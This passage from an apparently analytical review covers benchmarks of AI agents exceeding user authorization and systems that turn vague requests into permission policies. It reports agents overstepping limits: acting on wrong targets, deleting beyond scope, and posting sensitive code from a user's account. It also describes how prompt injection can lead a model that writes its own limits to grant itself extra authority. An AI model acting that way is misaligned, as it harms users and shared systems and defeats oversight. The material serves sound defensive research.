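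The agents ran in fully autonomous mode, with no permission prompts. Claude Code ran a small Anthropic model, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran a small OpenAI model. OpenCode, an open coding agent, ran both of those models and DeepSeek-v4.

| Agent software and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with an action | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
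| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The first range indicates how far to trust an action the agent has taken, and the second how often a prompt ended in an overstep. Neither estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made most of the prompts vague.

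(The paper also prints a rate for runs with no recorded action, which is 69.2% for OpenCode with Haiku. This conflicts with the other columns, which leave only 52.3%.)

Unclear targets worsened results the most. When agents acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with a prompt that named a unique object to 8.6% with the vaguest reference, and actions on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. The agents acted less often with the vaguest reference, in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%, but still far too often. As a share of all runs, safe successes therefore fell from about 48% to 5%, while oversteps rose from about 23% to 54%.

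In the command logs, agents pick a plausible object from the files around them and act on it without checking. This is the open-target problem from the decision theory, where no cautious guess exists.

Vague intent was less harmful. Among runs in which the agent acted, the rate of safe success fell from 50.9% to 29.4% across the four levels of vagueness. According to Ji and colleagues, agents can often recover from vague wording if only one object fits the request.

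Even when the prompt named a unique object, the agent went too far in 31.4% of the runs where it took an action. Some of those prompts were also vague about the operation, so the figure doesn't isolate cases where only the extent was left open. In a permission policy, the equivalent mistake would be to set the resource field correctly but make the operations or conditions too loose.

How often agents went too far also depended on what the task touched. The rate ranged from 14.4% of runs for work tracking to 37.6% for a project's software dependencies, and reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues present the 77.2% as a trend because that group has few task families. The last two groups involve shared settings such as traffic routes, quotas and alert rules, where a change affects more than the object the user named. Even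 if a policy's resource field named only one shared routing file, the policy would not prevent this kind of harm unless it also specified which entries the agent may change.

### Danger did not prompt questions

Telling the agent that it was working on a shared or production system made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of low-damage runs and 64.0% of high-damage runs, and refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. Claude Code with Haiku asked clarifying questions in 42.0% of low-damage runs and 47.1% of high-damage runs. Among runs with an action, the safe success rate was 42.4% for low-damage runs and 43.0% for high-damage runs.

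An agent following a value-of-information rule would behave differently, because when something is unclear, a question is more valuable the more harm a mistake could do. In 30 of the 32 versions, either the intent or the target is less than fully clear, so a careful agent should have asked noticeably more often when the potential damage was greater. Not asking can have serious consequences. In the PocketOS incident, for example, an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted a company's production database.

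The agents asked more often with each step that made the target less clear. Unclear intent had an uneven effect. Across its four levels, Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent asks when it can see what to ask. If it has found four branches that fit "the old one", it can easily ask which one the user means. A very vague instruction gives it no list of options, and a warning about production adds danger without pointing to a missing fact.

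This explanation fits the AM-Bench estimate that most constraint violations remained even when the agents' questions were answered. It also suggests that agents may notice and ask about a harmless gap but miss a serious one.

### Writing down what the user did not authorize

UnderSpecBench covers operations on software systems and mostly small models. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a wider range of tasks, including travel, healthcare and personal email. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had asked for.

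In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also posts a reply from the user's account that includes sensitive code. Zhang and colleagues encode each case as an authorization contract with three parts:

```
contract = (I, C, O)

I   the user's instruction
C   completion criteria; meeting any one counts as finishing
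O   unauthorized actions; taking any one counts as exceeding the instruction
```

In the forum case, *C* includes reporting the fix and *O* includes posting the reply. Because the two scores are independent, an agent can finish the task and still exceed the user's authorization. The agent sees only the instruction. The test environment doesn't block the actions in *O*, and the agent can always finish the task without them.

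The contract records part of what a test of permissions needs. *O* lists only some of the actions outside *W*, the set the user is willing to allow, so the test doesn't penalize an agent for overstepping in a way nobody listed.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 each attempted every task in three agent programs at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs. Another model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdicts on authorization in 97 of 100 cases.

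Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. Runs that completed the task had nearly the same rate (19.1%). Raising reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the overall rate (19.3% to 19.1%), although the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The stakes again had little effect. In each of 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorized action caused direct harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach, in one version but not in the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs of the harmful version and 20.8% of runs of the other, a gap that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when harm was possible.

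These figures come from tasks modelled on known failures, so users shouldn't expect one request in five to go wrong. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same rate, 19.51%, for coding agents, but its scenarios are also designed to provoke overreach.

AuthorizationBench classifies each task by its source of pressure, using 14 categories. One is vague authorization scope, in which the user states an outcome but not its extent, the objects it includes or where to stop. This closely matches open extent. Another category covers phrases with two distinct readings. Zhang and colleagues don't report a separate rate for either category, so the 19.2% can't be used as an estimate for vague requests.

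The closest result comes from 87 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the pressure on the agent is ordinary or malicious. The rate of unauthorized actions was 23.5% under ordinary pressure and 17.6% when an attacker had planted instructions. But ordinary pressure also includes inconvenient procedures and colleagues who make an overreach sound reasonable, neither of which makes the request underspecified.

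One disputed verdict shows why vague scope is hard to score. A user asked an AI agent to send the dates of her shows to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human reviewer considered the extra details unauthorized, but the model judging the run classified them as context.

### What decides how often agents ask

In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode, where more of its runs ended in a plan or a trial run that changed nothing. The difference was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked in 44.5% of runs inside Claude Code and 38.3% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex and Claude Code lead to more questions because they give the model an explicit tool for asking the user, and recommend choosing software that has one.

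Their own results give little support for that advice. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in the other program, yet it overstepped about as often (32.6% of runs against 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes (15.5% against 25.3%). The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and harmless trial runs more than mistakes. The two programs differ in other ways, so the questions may not have caused the drop in safe successes. Either way, a higher asking rate alone doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments.

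Other experiments with such a tool don't isolate its effect. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with information removed. On one set of programming tasks, access to a tool called `ask_user` raised GPT-5.2's success rate over three attempts by 22 points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave its agents a similar tool, but also told them in the prompt that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it. This added instruction alone could have made them ask more.

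AuthorizationBench offers indirect evidence that a missing tool explained much of the gap between Codex and OpenCode, and that the model determined how often an available tool was used. All three of its agent programs gave the model the same kind of tool for contacting the user. The share of runs in which the model asked a question before finishing was similar across the programs, from 28.5% to 34.7%. It varied more across models, from 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

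In AM-Bench, by contrast, asking rates varied more between agent programs than between models. AM-Bench tested four programs and five models from three developers, so the results may differ only because the two studies sampled different extremes.

It is also unclear how much the agent software affects overreach. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open agent that they describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, 74.8% against 69.9%, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. In AuthorizationBench, by contrast, the average unauthorized rate was 18.1% in OpenHands and 19.6% in Anthropic's agent software. A developer can't tell from a product's name how cautious it will be, because settings, versions and tasks differ.

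### Whether asking kept agents within scope

In AuthorizationBench, agents took unauthorized actions less often in runs where they asked the user something before completing the task (14.0% of 2,182 runs) than in runs where they didn't (21.6% of 4,682). After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and domain, the odds of an unauthorized action (the probability that one occurs divided by the probability that none does) were 0.60 times as high in runs with a question, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.75. The difference was in the same direction for every model and every agent program.

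This is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. The adjustment accounts for a task's domain but not for the task itself. Agents may be more likely both to ask about a boundary and to respect it when the task makes it easy to see. Runs in which the agent asked would then have fewer unauthorized actions even if the answers had no effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results look like this kind of selection. It asked in only 143 of 1,716 runs and took an unauthorized action in three of those (about 2%), compared with 21% of its other runs.

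Timing also complicates the comparison, because Zhang and colleagues counted any question asked before the task was complete, even one asked after the unauthorized action. In 214 of the 313 unauthorized runs that contained a question, the agent asked nothing until after the first violation, too late to prevent it.

If these 214 runs move to the group without a timely question, the rates become about 5% and 25%. This new comparison is unfair in a different way, although it seems to make the case for asking much stronger. An agent that never oversteps can ask at any point in its run, while one that oversteps on its second step has almost no time to ask first.

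The simulated user also made asking unusually effective. It knew the contract, refused every listed action that the agent proposed, and never widened the authorization. A real user might approve a proposal without reading it. To estimate the causal effect of asking, researchers would have to make the agent software require a question before the first change in a random half of the runs, then compare the two halves.

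### What carries over to the compile step

These experiments provide limited evidence about compiled permissions because neither benchmark tested a program that turns requests into permissions. A model that has to write out a policy might consider the limits more carefully than one carrying out a task, or it might make the same guesses and record them as rules. The test conditions were also restricted. UnderSpecBench used mainly small models and switched off all confirmation, and it notes that real workplaces have more context and more human checks. AuthorizationBench limited each run to about five minutes and 35 turns.

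The results do help estimate the chance that an agent uses a permission it shouldn't have. The earlier decision-theory example used an invented chance of one in ten, which, with a loss of 300, gave an expected loss of 30 for each step of over-grant. The agents in AuthorizationBench used a forbidden but available action in about one run in five. At that rate, the expected loss for each step would be about 60. For the overnight job, the best silent choice would then change from all-merged to own-merged, and a perfect answer would be worth 35 instead of 25. The true chance for an ordinary request is probably lower, since these tasks came from known failures.

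The findings about unclear targets support looking up names before asking, so that the model can see the possible matches. When a request leaves open how much the agent may change, a search doesn't reveal the gap. Software could instead show the model how many branches each candidate policy would let the agent delete (6, 26 or 35). The model would then see a choice between policies, and agents already tend to ask about choices they can see. This is an inference from the UnderSpecBench results, and someone or something would still have to propose the broader and narrower policies.

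Even then, a system that asks only when it notices a missing fact will overlook the limits that nobody mentioned. It needs a second trigger that starts from the possible harm. Ji and colleagues recommend that agent software require confirmation for irreversible or broad actions. At the compile step, the same idea could work as a check on each permission in a draft policy:

```
Does the request or trusted context clearly support this permission?
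    yes → keep it
    no  → could using it destroy something, or affect other people
          or shared systems?
              yes → ask
              no  → use the narrower reading and state the assumption
```

Under this proposed check, the system doesn't need to ask about permission to delete the user's own merged branches, since that work already exists in the main version, but it does need to ask about deleting colleagues' branches or unmerged work. The order of the two tests matters because a dangerous request can still be clear. If the user explicitly asks to delete a named production database, the system would learn nothing by asking which reading she intended. The harm from a refusal also counts, so before an unattended job the system should ask about an unclear permission if the narrower reading could stop the work.

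The first test is the weak point, because a model that reads "old branches" broadly may report that the request clearly supports deleting all of them. Ordinary software can partly compensate by keeping a list of operations that always count as harmful, such as forced deletion, recursive deletion and changes to production settings, and requiring the model to quote the words that authorize each one. If the request contains no such words, the system asks the user, even if the model is confident.

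UnderSpecBench could be adapted to test such a system. Each task lists the object the user wants changed and the objects that must stay untouched. Researchers could give the 32 versions of an instruction to a compile step instead of an agent, then count how many protected objects the resulting policy would let an agent change and how often it would block the intended action. Comparing the results for low and high potential damage would show whether the check on harm makes the system ask more often when a mistake could do more damage.

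## Evaluations of systems that turn requests into permissions

Systems that write policies give more direct evidence about the compile step than experiments on agents without a policy restricting them. Researchers have built several such systems since 2025. Given the payments request, some would choose one meaning of "old" without telling the user, one would allow every plausible meaning, and one would look for the answer in the organisation's records. There are few measurements of how these systems handle unclear requests. The PAuth and Sapien papers propose confirming or clarifying the request with the user first, but neither tests this.

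### Predicting permissions from a task description

The simplest design treats turning a request into permissions as a classification problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests a model that reads a task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. A fixed limit on each department's permissions and a few handwritten rules can then remove permissions from the prediction.

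The data consist of 600 invented requests at an invented company, each labelled with the smallest set of permissions that would complete it. The study used 500 to train the classifier and 100 to test it. It counts an over-grant when the system grants at least one permission outside the labelled set, and an under-grant when the system withholds at least one permission in the set. The labels record what a task needs (*N*), not what the user is willing to allow (*W*), so the user might accept some of these over-grants.

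| Classifier | Requests with an over-grant | Requests with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-frequency model | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the data | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |

With only 100 test requests, each rate is uncertain by roughly six to ten percentage points. The standard for real use, set before the experiments, required under-grants on fewer than 10% of requests and a precision of at least 0.90. None of the six settings tried for each of the two stronger classifiers met the limit on under-grants.

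Those settings are thresholds. In one, the system grants a high-risk permission only if the classifier is at least 70% confident that the task needs it, and a low-risk one if it is at least 30% confident. By the rule given earlier for widening a policy, a 70% threshold is right if a wrong grant is about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With the losses invented for the payments request, the right threshold would be 86% while the user is at her desk and 37.5% overnight, but a threshold that depends only on the permission would be the same in both cases.

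The classifier's permissions are also too coarse for the payments request. If one of the 15 permissions covered changes to code repositories, the correct label would be the same whether the user meant their own merged branches, all merged branches or all inactive branches. Asking whose branches the user meant would be pointless, since no permission in the list could record the answer. At the study's recommended setting, a quarter of the trained classifier's over-grants involved `database_read`, which covers both harmless and sensitive data, and the study recommends splitting such permissions before improving the classifier.

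*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar judgement in the authorization server, which issues access tokens. The server compares the agent's request for access with the meaning of its task and issues a token with only the scopes the task needs. A newer system of this kind, *CAPMAS* (2026), matches the wording of a query against descriptions of 3,176 tools and selects at most ten. Its best model found exactly the right set for about 91% of synthetic tasks. For the payments request, a perfect match would be `delete_branch`, which again does not specify which branches the agent may delete.

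### Treating the task itself as the authorization

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, which grants narrower permissions than OAuth, the standard that most websites use to give other programs access to a user's account. An OAuth permission specifies a type of operation, such as transferring money, but not the amount or the recipient. Under PAuth, the user signs the text of a task, and that signature authorizes exactly the calls that the task implies.

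Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase uses its own language model to translate the request into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from the program the one payment Chase should expect. When Citi reports a balance of $1,200, it signs the figure so that the agent can't alter it. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $301 or pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

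When a task leaves out a value that the service needs, or refers to a file for it, the program contains a placeholder that no real value can match, so the service asks the user when the agent makes the call. For the payments request, the result would depend on how the model translated "old". If it wrote a filter for merged branches created by the requester, PAuth would enforce own-merged and the user would never learn there had been a choice. If it wrote the placeholder, every deletion would trigger a permission prompt.

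Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on five shopping tasks they wrote and 95 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks needed a dialog. The researchers then rewrote the unclear tasks, for example by changing "add her to the necessary channels" to an instruction to add her to "general" and "random". After this change, none of the tasks needed a dialog. With either wording, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks.

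The paper's abstract gives only the result for the rewritten tasks. The shopping tasks were complete from the start, so the 29 dialogs came from the 95 AgentDojo tasks, about 31% of them. These dialogs are a reasonable response to a missing value, but they appear while the agent is working, and each concerns one call. The test also doesn't show how a system would obtain the missing facts, because the researchers supplied them. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that an agent could restate its interpretation and have the user confirm it before starting, but they did not test this.

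The PAuth paper also argues that translation errors are mostly harmless. PAuth blocks everything that no rule permits, so a mistaken program would do harm only if it happened to permit an unwanted call, which is very unlikely when the call contains a particular account number and amount. This is convincing for random errors, but a misreading of "old" isn't random. If the service's model writes a filter for all inactive branches, an agent that reads the request the same way will propose exactly the deletions that the filter permits. The 634 test calls changed values, used unrelated tools or skipped a condition, so they don't test an agent that follows a plausible but broader reading of the task.

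### Allowing every reading

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a model write a policy from the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. The policy describes permitted sequences of calls, and later calls can depend on the results of earlier ones. In Sapien's notation, a policy for the payments request might look like this:

```
list_branches(repo="payments")@seen
  . delete_branch(repo="payments", branch=PREDICATE(is_old))*
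```

The agent must list the branches before it deletes any. The policy stores the list as `seen`, and a short function, `is_old`, checks each proposed deletion against it. The star means the agent may delete any number of branches that pass the check.

Tiffany and colleagues state that when a prompt allows several valid actions, Sapien permits all of them. Here `is_old` would accept every branch that any reading covers, which gives all-inactive. Likewise, if an inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, a request to "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such requests and ask the user before writing the policy.

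To measure security, they assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They ran the tests on AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of permitted tools for each task.

| | AgentDojo, four models | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
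|---|---|---|
| Attacks that Sapien's policy ruled out | 93.2–95.2% | 64.6% |
| Attacks that the tool list ruled out | 82.7–86.8% | 32.4% |
| Average time to write Sapien's policy | 43–100 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Average time to write the tool list | 18–23 seconds | 28 seconds |

The remaining attacks give some idea of how often Sapien grants too much access. Most exploited text that the agent reads or writes, which fixed rules can't be used to judge. Overly loose policies accounted for 1.8% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. On Toolathlon, these policies often named the right repository or folder but not the exact file. This is the same kind of error as allowing deletion throughout `payments` when the user meant only her own branches.

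Under-grants caused few task failures. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. Some policies were too literal, such as one that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". When Sapien refused a call on AgentDojo, the agent often couldn't recover. Only 17 of 54 refusals led to a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a refusal failed.

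PAuth's results show that many AgentDojo tasks leave something out, so the test includes unclear requests, but Tiffany and colleagues don't report results for them separately. Their security measure counts an excess permission only if it helps with one of the attacks they listed, so a policy that let a well-behaved agent delete a colleague's unfinished branch could still get a perfect score.

The tool list is a simplified imitation of Conseca, an earlier design described in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), so its figures are weak evidence of how Conseca itself performs. Conseca also writes a policy for each request, but its policy generator reads trusted context as well as the prompt and the tool documentation. If the developer marked the team's branch rules as trusted, Conseca could use them to choose own-merged. Conseca refuses any action that breaks the policy and returns the reason.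 The agent can then propose something else or ask the user to confirm, so the user is involved only after the policy is in force.

### Looking up the answer

*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) deals with requests that employees send to an IT help desk, such as "I need access to our GitLab." A university may run several GitLab servers, so the request is unclear to anyone who doesn't know the employee. NLAC gives a language model records of users, devices and services, which the model uses to identify the server the employee means.

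The model outputs a proposed rule change. Each department controls which connections may enter and leave its systems, and a connection works only if the departments at both ends allow it. If someone in one lab asks to "do experiments with the robot arm", the model identifies the robot's controller in another lab, and the policy owners in each lab must approve any change to that lab's rules.

Wessner and colleagues created 450 vague requests for an invented organisation with more than 1,000 users and 500 services. The best models were up to 96.9% accurate on small networks, but some fell below 20% as the network grew. Accuracy on larger networks reached 98.7% when the system gave the model only the records most similar to the request, the strongest result for unclear requests among these systems. But every request has one intended policy that the records are supposed to reveal, so the scores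 don't measure whether models notice when the records contain no answer. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish granting access to the wrong server from refusing access needlessly.

For the payments request, records of this kind would help most with the unspecified target. If the user belongs to the team that runs `payments-api`, the system can rule out `payments-web`. The records would settle the extent of the cleanup only if someone had written down the team's cleanup rules. The approval step is also useful, because the repository's owner may know that a colleague still needs a branch that the requester considers old.

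### Starting with little

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that an agent start with a small baseline of permissions and request more as it works, up to a limit the owner sets in advance. Extra permissions expire, and each one uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a resource. A multiplier increases the amount used as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as holding sensitive data, untrusted input and a way to send data out. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of these three properties and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third.

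The agent sees these prices before it chooses an action. The paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool over 30% of the time, and a visible price might discourage that. For the payments request, the agent would list the branches with its baseline permissions and then request write access to the repository. Write access to both `payments-api` and `payments-web` has a combined weight of 6, compared with 3 for one of them, so the price would discourage the agent from requesting both. But the proposal prices a type of operation on a resource, so permission to delete 6 branches would have the same price as permission to delete 35. The design is untested, and the paper calls its performance an open question.

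*Progent* (2025) is an earlier system that also changes permissions during the work. It writes a policy from the user's query, and after a tool call a model judges whether the result requires the restrictions to change. Tiffany and colleagues say the model then rewrites the rules, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* says the system narrows permissions automatically and expands them only with approval. If the model can expand permissions alone, seeing a list of inactive branches could lead it to permit their deletion, whereas an approval requirement would leave that decision to the user.

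### Four strategies compared

These designs suggest four strategies for an unclear request. The system can consult trusted records first, ask the user before compiling, start with a narrow policy and widen it on request, or leave one part of the policy open until the agent has learned more. No study has compared all four on the same requests, but the invented probabilities and losses used earlier show how they differ on the payments request.

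The table assumes that asking the user carries a penalty of 10 and that she answers correctly. Useful records raise the probability of own-merged from 0.5 to 0.9 and leave 0.1 for all-merged. Outdated records lead the system to choose own-merged with the same confidence, although the original probabilities still hold. Granting no deletions counts as one step narrower than own-merged.

| Strategy | Expected loss, user present | Expected loss, overnight |
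|---|---|---|
| Consult records that are correct | 0.5 | 5 |
| Consult records that are outdated | 3.5 | 35 |
| Ask before compiling | 10 | 10 |
| Start with own-merged and widen on request | 3.5 | 35 |
| Leave the deletion rule open until the user has seen the list | 10 | 85 |

When trusted records are good, the system doesn't need to ask a question, even overnight, because the remaining loss of 5 is less than the loss from asking. Outdated records are dangerous because they give the system the wrong answer and remove its reason to ask. Relying on records also fails when they identify the repository but not the extent of the permission, when the user wants an exception to the usual rule, or when people who shouldn't set permissions can edit the records. In a large organisation, the search may miss the record that matters.

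If the system asks its question before compiling the request into permissions, the loss is the same day and night because the user answers before any work starts. This holds only if the system notices the missing detail and offers the interpretation the user has in mind. It fails if she hasn't thought about her colleagues' branches and can't decide without seeing them, or if she picks an option without reading it. The policy language must also be able to express her answer, so a system with a single permission for changing repositories would not work.

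Starting with narrow permissions works well when someone is available and the possible readings of the request are nested. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this approach. But a single narrowest grant doesn't always exist. The same paper notes that Google's catalogue of 517 online interfaces can list several scopes for one operation, any of which is enough, and leaves the choice to the developer. If two such scopes each allow something the other doesn't, neither is narrower. A request that leaves its target open has the same problem.

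The strategy also depends on the agent asking for more permissions. In the Sapien tests on AgentDojo, agents could see their list of permitted tools and tended to stop instead of trying an unlisted one, so the list blocked only one call across all four models. An agent with the own-merged policy might delete six branches and report that it has finished without mentioning the other 20. Counting blocked calls would then miss that the policy permitted too little. The software should make the agent report what it left undone because of the policy.

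Sapien can leave part of a policy open and fill it in while the agent works. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list" and gives a web address, the first policy permits only fetching that page. The policy generator then reads the page and writes rules for the tasks on it. In one AgentDojo task, a to-do list that arrived by email required a reply. The plain tool list did not allow sending email because the user's prompt didn't mention it, so the task failed. Sapien waited until the agent had read the email and then allowed a reply only to its sender.

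This approach suits requests that name the source of the missing details. The payments request names none, so the user would have to fill the gap herself, which Sapien doesn't support. She could answer more easily after seeing the 35 branches, but if she has gone home by then, the agent can't delete anything until morning, which produces the loss of 85. Leaving a part open also fails if an attacker can edit the source. In their security tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that filling a gap from such a source would permit every possible call. Filling a gap also adds a delay, which averaged between 74 and 196 seconds, depending on the model.

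### When a model writes its own limits

All these strategies use a model in the compile step, so the circularity objection from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies to them. If an attacker manipulates a model that writes its own limits, the model can grant itself extra authority, and the checker then enforces the limits the attacker chose. The same risk arises each time the model can revise the policy.

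Having the user approve the policy gives the final decision to someone the attacker doesn't control. When an agent rewrites an unclear task in PAuth, the user must check the highlighted changes and sign the new text. In NLAC, approval comes from the owners of the affected systems. Approval is also the only one of the usual replies that can catch an honest misreading, since the user knows what she meant. Its weakness is that it depends on people paying attention. Sharma and colleagues list careful user review of every task among PAuth's trust assumptions, and South and colleagues warned that people may miss subtle errors in a translated policy. The next section covers how people handle such decisions, including work on Sketch-based Access Control and permission prediction.

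Templates limit what a model can write. A person could prepare a branch-cleanup template that always requires `merged` and lets the model fill in only the repository and the creator. A manipulated model could then allow the deletion of colleagues' merged branches, but not unmerged ones. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) goes further by using a reviewed file for each task that lists the permitted actions and resources and that the model can't write or expand. Its experiments test enforcement, so they don't show how a system would choose the right file for an unclear request.

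Fixed limits also block legitimate work when they are too coarse. In the task-based scoping study, three handwritten rules removed risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. With the classifier switched off, the rules reduced the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5–13.6%, but also blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the pair, but the department's ceiling included both.

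The third reply is to separate the compiler from the agent. Sapien's policy generator writes the initial policy from only the user's prompt and the tool documentation, so text planted in an email or web page can't change that policy. The generator reads outside text only later, to fill gaps from sources the user's request pointed to. Tiffany and colleagues add that turning a prompt into a policy is a narrower job than carrying out a long task, so a model has less room to drift from its instructions. This answers much of the objection about attackers. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that its policy generator is safe, and Sapien's security results depend on the same assumption.

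Separation can break down in ordinary use, because a user may paste an email into her request and the compiler will then read whatever the sender wrote. The task-based scoping study acknowledges that its classifier would grant too many permissions if the task description were manipulated. Tool documentation can also be a risk. Sapien trusts it, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lists tool descriptions among the inputs an attacker might control.

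Separation also does not give the compiler better judgement. In the Sapien tests, each run used the same model to write the policy and to act as the agent. If that model tends to read "old branches" broadly, the compiler will permit the broad reading and the agent will act on it, even without an attack. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes credentials that can only become narrower as one agent passes them to another. A model may still choose the original scope, however, and the restriction on widening does not correct a scope that was too broad from the start.

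The three replies therefore cover different failures, and a compile step could combine them. A separate compiler would fill in a template written by a person, and the user would decide only the fields the request left open. For the payments request, she would choose between "mine" and "everyone's" instead of reviewing a whole policy.

### Forming the question before reading untrusted text

A clarifying question needs the same protection as a policy. The user can choose only from the readings the model offers, and she relies on its description of each one. If the model has read text from an attacker, that text may influence which readings it includes and how it describes them. The user's answer would then grant a permission based on distorted options, and the record would show that she had approved it.

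The compiler should therefore write the question using only the user's request, the permission templates, and records it has reason to trust. In the payments case, these are enough to show that the request doesn't specify the branches' creator or merge status. The compiler doesn't need commit messages or branch contents, which many people can write.

This seems to conflict with the case for looking at the repository before asking. Some gaps appear only after a search, and the user can answer more easily if she knows that the choices would allow 6, 26 or 35 deletions. Ordinary software can supply those facts without showing a model any free text. It can count the branches that match each policy, or check how many repositories match "payments", and insert the results into a question that the compiler has already written. Anyone who can create a branch can choose its name, so the interface should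 show names to the user as plain data and keep them out of the compiler's prompt.

The user's answer to a clarifying question also needs protection. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *ASPI* and found that agents were substantially more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which planted text redirects a model, when they sought clarification than when they carried out a fully specified task. The safest reply is a choice among fixed options that goes straight from the user's screen to the compiler. If the user types an answer, the compiler can translate it into the open fields and show her the resulting rule before it takes effect. A reply that reaches the compiler through the agent, an email or a shared document shouldn't be able to widen the policy.

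## Studies of people answering permission questions

A user's chance of catching a misread policy before she approves it depends on how carefully she reads it, and tests with simulated users can't measure how carefully people read. Most of the evidence from real people is about permission prompts, with less about questions they answer before the work starts.

### Approving commands one at a time

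Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this classifier with human reviewers. The results need independent confirmation because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published them to explain why it was changing the default.

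The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, although approving it ran nothing dangerous. Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

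| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement (800 and 6), and the other cells can be calculated by subtraction. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Software developer Simon Willison points out that auto mode still missed 11%.

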